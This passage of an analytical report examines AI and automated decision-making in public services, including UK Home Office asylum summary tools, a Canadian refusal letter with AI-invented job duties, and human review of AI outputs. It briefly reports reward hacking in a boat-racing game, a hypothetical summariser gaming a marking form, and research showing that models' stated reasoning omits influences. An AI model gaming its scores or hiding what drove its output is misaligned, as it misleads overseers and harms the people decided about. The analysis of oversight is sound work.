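Institutional approval can become a formality, just as a reviewer's sign-off can, and Green's procedure is vulnerable to this too. Research reviewed in the Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments* suggests that officials often complete impact assessments minimally, and sometimes too late to consider alternatives. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined all 409 entries in Canada's federal AI register and warn that disclosure without a way to challenge systems could become a "performative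 compliance exercise". A council that receives a long technical report the night before a vote is no better placed to make a considered decision than a caseworker with 200 files. It needs time, independent advice and a realistic option to refuse.

Agencies also assess themselves. Canadian departments score their own systems, and Government of Canada (2025) guidance on peer review lets them select their own reviewers, including paid contractors. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends including affected groups where possible but does not require it. Self-assessment has some value, because the agency knows its system best and a false answer leaves evidence. But the officials behind Robodebt misled other parts of government, so a questionnaire that relies on honest answers cannot be the only safeguard. An outside body could choose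 the reviewers and repeat a random sample of assessments.

The objection about delay is harder to answer, because officials make mistakes too. Suppose they decide 10,000 cases a month and get 12% wrong, while a new system would get 8% wrong. A six-month approval process would then cause 2,400 avoidable errors. But if the system got 15% wrong, it would add 300 errors a month, or 10,800 if it lasted for three years, as Robodebt did. If approval always caught a bad system, the delay would prevent more errors than it caused, on average, whenever the chance of the system being bad was above about 18%. If approval caught a bad system only half the time, the threshold would rise to about 31%.

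Agencies can shorten the delay for systems that do little harm or are easy to reverse, and run a small trial in which officials still make the decisions. Green adds that an agency that rejects an algorithm need not keep the old process. It could hire more staff, simplify its rules or use software for a different part of the job.

The last objection is that people who receive a wrong decision cannot question an institution as easily as they can question a person. Canada's Directive makes a senior official responsible for each system, but that official answers to the government, not to the applicant. Institutional oversight therefore also needs an appeal process in which a caseworker can reopen the file.

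### Tests of AI developers

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a similar burden of proof for developers of the most advanced AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Like Green, he wants a check before harm occurs that is not left to the organisation that benefits.

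Testing a developer's model can show whether it has dangerous abilities or tends to make certain mistakes. It cannot show whether a benefits agency has the legal power to use the model in a particular way, whether its records are up to date, whether its staff have time to question the output or whether its rule is fair. A model could pass every safety test and still calculate correctly under an unfair rule, such as one that averages a claimant's income, because the department had set it up to do so.

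## What changes when advanced AI systems make or draft the decision

Public bodies have started to use general-purpose AI on individual cases, mostly to summarise files, search guidance or draft text. In the best-documented uses from 2026, an official still formally makes the decision. But if the AI system's account of a case is wrong, an official who relies on it can apply the rules correctly and still get the wrong result.

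### Where public bodies use general-purpose AI

Some of this use is unofficial. For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work on or with AI in UK public services, with a focus on support for children with special educational needs. Interviewees said some council staff secretly paste internal case notes into ChatGPT, against national guidance. One counted more than a thousand council users a month. If AI introduces a mistake into a child's file this way, the council may have no record that AI was involved.

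Other uses are official. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Britain's courts service, prosecution service and schools inspectorate have all registered summarising tools.

In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) also tested language models on caseworkers' notes from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The agency worried that it was keeping some families involved for too long, so the researchers used the models to track families' progress towards agreed goals. The models could flag progress and gaps, but they missed developments that only a social worker's judgement would recognise, and staff most wanted help with those. The main model, Llama 3.1, dates from 2024, so a current one might do better.

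### Asylum interviews in the UK

The Home Office, the ministry that decides UK asylum claims, uses two AI tools. One searches and summarises official information about claimants' home countries, and the other summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants the government to suspend both tools, reports that all caseworkers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the interview tool since April 2026. It also reports that both run on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024 and has since surpassed several times.

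The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that, in pilots in 2024, caseworkers given AI summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group, and an AI search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Sampled decisions met the Home Office's quality standard about as often with the tools as without them.

That finding is weak evidence about live use of the summary tool. During the pilot, specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office then gave the tool to every caseworker without this full check.

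| | Pilot in 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that specialists checked | All | 203, or about 0.3% by Open Rights Group's estimate |
| Summaries that failed | 9% | 22% at the first review |
| Failed again at a second review | No second review reported | 30 of 56, or 15% of the original 203 |

The live figures, from Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, do not prove that the tool got worse, because specialists may have used a different standard in the pilot. But if the sample was representative and the tool summarised about 70,000 cases in those four months, even the 15% figure would mean more than 10,000 poor summaries.

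The marking form also puts little weight on missing facts. Illingworth reports that a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or if it scores badly for consistency. Specialists also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail on that score alone.

### A refusal based on the wrong job

In February 2026, Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health scientist at McMaster University with a PhD in the immunology of ageing, as Powell (2026) explains in an advice column for the Jamaica Gleaner. The department decided that her duties did not match the work experience she claimed. But according to The Gleaner (2026), the refusal letter described her job as wiring control circuits and building robot panels, which she had never done or mentioned in her application. The department said in the letter that it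 had used generative AI and that an officer had verified everything the AI produced.

haroldbasset, in *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, blames the AI for inventing the duties. An officer who confused two applicants' files could have made the same mistake, but in either case the check failed to catch something that anyone who compared the letter with the application would have noticed.

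The department also told Adé that it had not used generative AI to make or recommend the decision. That may be true, but the refusal rested on a false description of her job. A year earlier, IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, a briefing for ministers, had ruled out generative AI even "in support of decision-making". A ban on AI decisions offers little protection if the department can count an AI-written summary as support.

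### The case for wider use

Officials make many mistakes without AI. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, calculates that 54% of sampled UK asylum decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, though the Home Office's own figure was 62%. Assessors thought another 40% had serious faults but probably reached the right outcome, and 6% probably reached the wrong one. In 2023, the department quickly recruited more than 800 caseworkers without testing them for the skills the job required. Caseworkers typically left after about 11 months.

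An AI system that can process a whole file and all the relevant guidance might well do better than a new recruit under pressure to meet a target. It could also avoid some of the failures of older systems. A model could detect from an assessor's free-text notes that a person is an amputee, even if the form has no box for it. In a Michigan fraud case, a model could have flagged that the file contained no evidence of intent.

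Speed matters to the people waiting as well as to the government. A refugee whose claim takes a year spends that year unable to plan a life. AI could also answer a claimant's questions about what evidence is missing, in their own language and at any hour.

The time savings have not yet appeared in the Home Office's output. Electronic Immigration Network reports that, since April 2026, the department has made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month than in the same period of 2025, while the average time from interview to decision has risen by 29%. Staff shortages or policy changes could explain this, so these figures do not show that the tools slow staff down, but ministers cannot yet cite faster decisions as proof that the tools work.

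### The case against

Critics worry that responsibility for decisions weakens as officials come to depend on these systems. Spatola argues that time pressure and productivity targets make it rational for staff to accept AI output without much thought, especially when the effort of questioning it outweighs the apparent benefit. Asylum caseworkers face these pressures. In the inspector's survey, 84% said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work over its quality. Inspectors also found that some staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT improperly in interviews and decision letters.

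A caseworker who has always worked from AI summaries may never learn to find the important passage in a 50-page transcript, but still signs the decision. When a UK inspectorate was considering whether to investigate the Home Office's AI asylum tools, a Home Office spokesperson said that trained caseworkers make asylum decisions and use AI only to navigate records and policy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

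Responsibility also spreads to suppliers. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that an agency using a general-purpose model does not control how the model is trained and may be unable to tell whether an error came from the training data, the model's design or the agency's own instructions. An interviewee in Lyu and colleagues' study described councils as "at the mercy of vendors" when they ask for changes. But an agency chooses its supplier and can refuse to use a tool it cannot examine, which is a reason to hold it responsible for that choice.

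### Sign-off when the reviewer reads only the summary

In a hypothetical asylum case, a woman says on page 41 of her transcript that police visited her mother after she fled. The AI summary accurately describes her arrest and her journey but leaves out the visit. Her caseworker sees no sign that the authorities are still looking for her and refuses the claim. A manager who reads the summary and the decision finds them consistent.

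Ministers say the summary should not replace reading the transcript, because caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, according to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reviewing the transcript, so the summary saves time only if it replaces some of the reading. That is plausible but not certain, because some caseworkers said the summary reminded them what a case was about, which could help them read the whole transcript faster. The pilot did not measure how much of the transcript caseworkers skipped, if any.

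The summaries in the pilot also lacked references to the transcript. Page references would make false statements easier to catch, and Spatola cites research suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them takes less effort than doing the task unaided. But they can't lead a reader to facts the summary omits. The claimant is most likely to notice an omission, but although she can correct the interview record, she never sees the summary. Sending her both would take very little extra work.

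The Home Office could also measure the problem by removing one decisive fact from a set of test summaries and counting how many caseworkers find it in the transcript.

A more accurate system makes sign-off harder to justify. In the earlier calculation, a reviewer of a system with a 5% error rate had to be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer has to be more than 99 times as likely. Hardly any reviewer could do that with the same information as the system and less expertise. A reviewer who speaks to the claimant or checks an original document has a better chance, because that can reveal information the system did not have.

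### Which cases reach a reviewer

An agency might instead send people only the cases where the AI seems uncertain. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, November 2026) shows how easily this can go wrong. Yorke used GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and compared the results with labels that people had assigned. Yorke tried eight reasonable setups, which differed in details such as whether the instructions included examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

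The setups matched the human labels at almost the same rate, between 68.2% and 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the setup. In one of these questions, an MP asked for help for women facing domestic violence and described a refuge in financial crisis. Five setups classed it as law and crime, and three as social welfare.

Yorke then applied a simple rule: send an answer to a person if the model's confidence score is below 0.99. The share sent for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. Approximate numbers for two of the setups, worked out from the published percentages, show what this would mean for a reviewer:

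| Setup | Answers sent for review | Answers that differ from the human label | Differing answers sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 432 of 1,200 | 365 | 240 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 11 of 1,200 | 378 | 6 |

When the model reasoned step by step, even a perfect reviewer would have missed nearly every disagreement with the human labels. One likely reason is that the software took the confidence score from a single point in the model's output. That point could come before the final answer, so the score might not have measured confidence in that answer at all. An agency could find such a fault by checking a random sample of the answers that the rule did not flag. In a sample of 200, about 63 would have differed from the human label.

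The experiment did not involve real reviewers or decisions about individuals, and some questions have no single right topic. A newer model might give more consistent answers, but it would not necessarily fix the routing fault, which came from how the software used the model. Yorke also examined 37 UK and EU policy documents and found that they call for human oversight but do not consistently require organisations to report how they choose which outputs people see.

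### Reasons that may not explain the result

Neither asylum tool appears on the UK's public register of algorithms, and the Home Office has refused to publish the instructions it gives the summary tool. A minister confirmed in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament that claimants receive no details of the tools. Electronic Immigration Network reported that, in March 2026, lawyers commissioned by Open Rights Group concluded that parts of the Home Office's use of the tools are probably unlawful, particularly where applicants are not informed. This is advice to a campaign group, not a court ruling, but the secrecy is hard to defend because claimants cannot challenge a summary if they do not know it exists.

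Publishing a language model's instructions would help less than publishing Ofqual's formula did, because nobody can work out what the model will write just by reading its instructions. Anyone with a school's data could use Ofqual's formula to work out the school's predicted grades.

An agency could ask the model for its reasons, but those may leave out what influenced the result. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints about the answer into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, and their rates may differ. In casework, an earlier official's note that a claimant "seems evasive" could influence a recommendation whose stated reasons mention only gaps in the evidence.

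A written reason can still be useful if it contains facts that the person can check. The letter described the job, so Adé could show that her refusal was wrong without knowing how the AI had produced the description.

An agency can find out what influenced a result by changing one fact and running the case again, as Stewart proposes. With a language model, it has to run each version many times because the output can vary even when the input doesn't. Yorke ran one setup five times without changing anything, and 5.4% of the questions received a different label at least once. If a model recommends refusing a grant in 19 of 20 runs when the file includes a deposit from a relative, and in 1 of 20 when it does not, the deposit almost certainly affects the recommendation, whatever reason the model gives.

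Training can add a further problem, because a system can score well without doing what its developers wanted. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Clark and Amodei, then at OpenAI, describes an AI system trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The system learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. Without finishing the race, it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

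The problem in the boat race could also affect any agency that trains a casework model on scores from its own staff. For instance, if the Home Office trained a summariser to pass its current marking form, the model might learn to write clear, consistent summaries that leave out important facts, because a summary cannot fail on that form for missing facts on its own.

### Appeals against a model that changes

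An appeal adds little if the same model drafts the decision and then assesses the challenge to it. In Yorke's experiment, all eight setups agreed on the label for each of 908 questions, but that label differed from the human one for 191 of them (21%). An agency that reworded its instructions and asked the model again might mistake such agreement for independent confirmation. A model from another company would be a better check, though it might share some of the same weaknesses, and a person who can hear new evidence would be better than either model.

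Appeals also depend on being able to reconstruct the original decision, which can be hard because suppliers update their models and an agency may change its instructions several times a year. Yorke's study had this problem. Its raw outputs were lost when the cloud environment storing them was deleted, and the repeat runs took place five months later under a model name that did not specify the exact version. Yorke therefore could not tell how much of the difference between the two sets of results came from the setup and how much from changes to the model.

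An agency should save the model version, instructions, supplied documents and output for every case. Running the case again may still give a different answer, so the tribunal should look at the saved output. It should also decide the case afresh from the evidence, because it can correct a mistake without reproducing it.

AI may help claimants too. Rystrøm and colleagues expect AI agents to make it much easier for people to deal with government, and warn that the extra requests could overwhelm agencies. AI could help people who now give up to write appeals. In the earlier example of 800 harmful errors, raising the share of people who appealed did far more good than deciding each appeal better. But an agency that receives five times as many appeals will be tempted to use AI to answer them, perhaps the same AI that made the mistakes.

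### Errors that come to light late

The risks grow when a system can act as well as write. Estonia is adding a language model to Bürokratt, a government chatbot, so the chatbot can collect information from different public databases on a citizen's behalf. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that agencies must monitor such agents while they work, because a check at the end may come after the agent has acted.

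Agencies can be slow to notice errors even when the AI only drafts text. Illingworth writes that asylum caseworkers can flag a bad summary only through an inbox, which received seven reports in four months, even though specialists failed more than a fifth of the summaries they checked. Electronic Immigration Network reports that the Home Office has stopped testing the search tool.

Errors found late would do more harm if the AI could also act. If a benefits agency's AI agent wrongly told another department that a claimant had left the country, she could lose her income and fall behind on her rent before anyone at the agency noticed. Requiring a person to approve such messages would prevent some of these errors. Agencies could also notify the claimant at once, since she would know the message was false.

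### Which lessons of the 2020 grades carry over

| | England's grading model | A general-purpose model that drafts decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | One fixed formula | Learned patterns, guided by written instructions |
| Running the same case twice | Same result | Result can differ |
| Evidence about the person | Mainly a place in the rank order, for larger classes | Potentially the whole file |
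| How errors appear | Across the country on one morning | One case at a time |

The objection that students received "someone else's D" applies least to advanced AI systems. A system that reads a claimant's own evidence can treat her more individually than a formula based on a school's past results could treat a student, although patterns from other people's cases may still influence it in ways that nobody can see. The public pressure that forced the withdrawal of the grades would be harder to build among asylum claimants, because they receive decisions separately and have never seen their summaries.

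The Home Office's test of its summaries had almost the same flaw as Ofqual's test of its model, because each left out a source of error that was present in live use. Ofqual tested its model with rank orders taken from real exam marks, but then used it with teachers' rankings. The Home Office tested summaries after specialists had removed the bad ones, but then gave caseworkers summaries that hardly anyone had checked.

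An advanced AI system can still be given a bad aim. Suppose a government told one to keep the share of successful asylum claims at last year's level. If the share of good claims rose above that level, the system would have to recommend refusing some of them, however well it read each file. Williamson set Ofqual's target in a published letter, but this instruction could be in a prompt that the public never sees.

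England could also withdraw its automated grades quickly because teachers had already submitted their own. An asylum system could fall back on its caseworkers only if they still knew how to decide a claim from the transcript, and many may have started the job after the system began using AI summaries.
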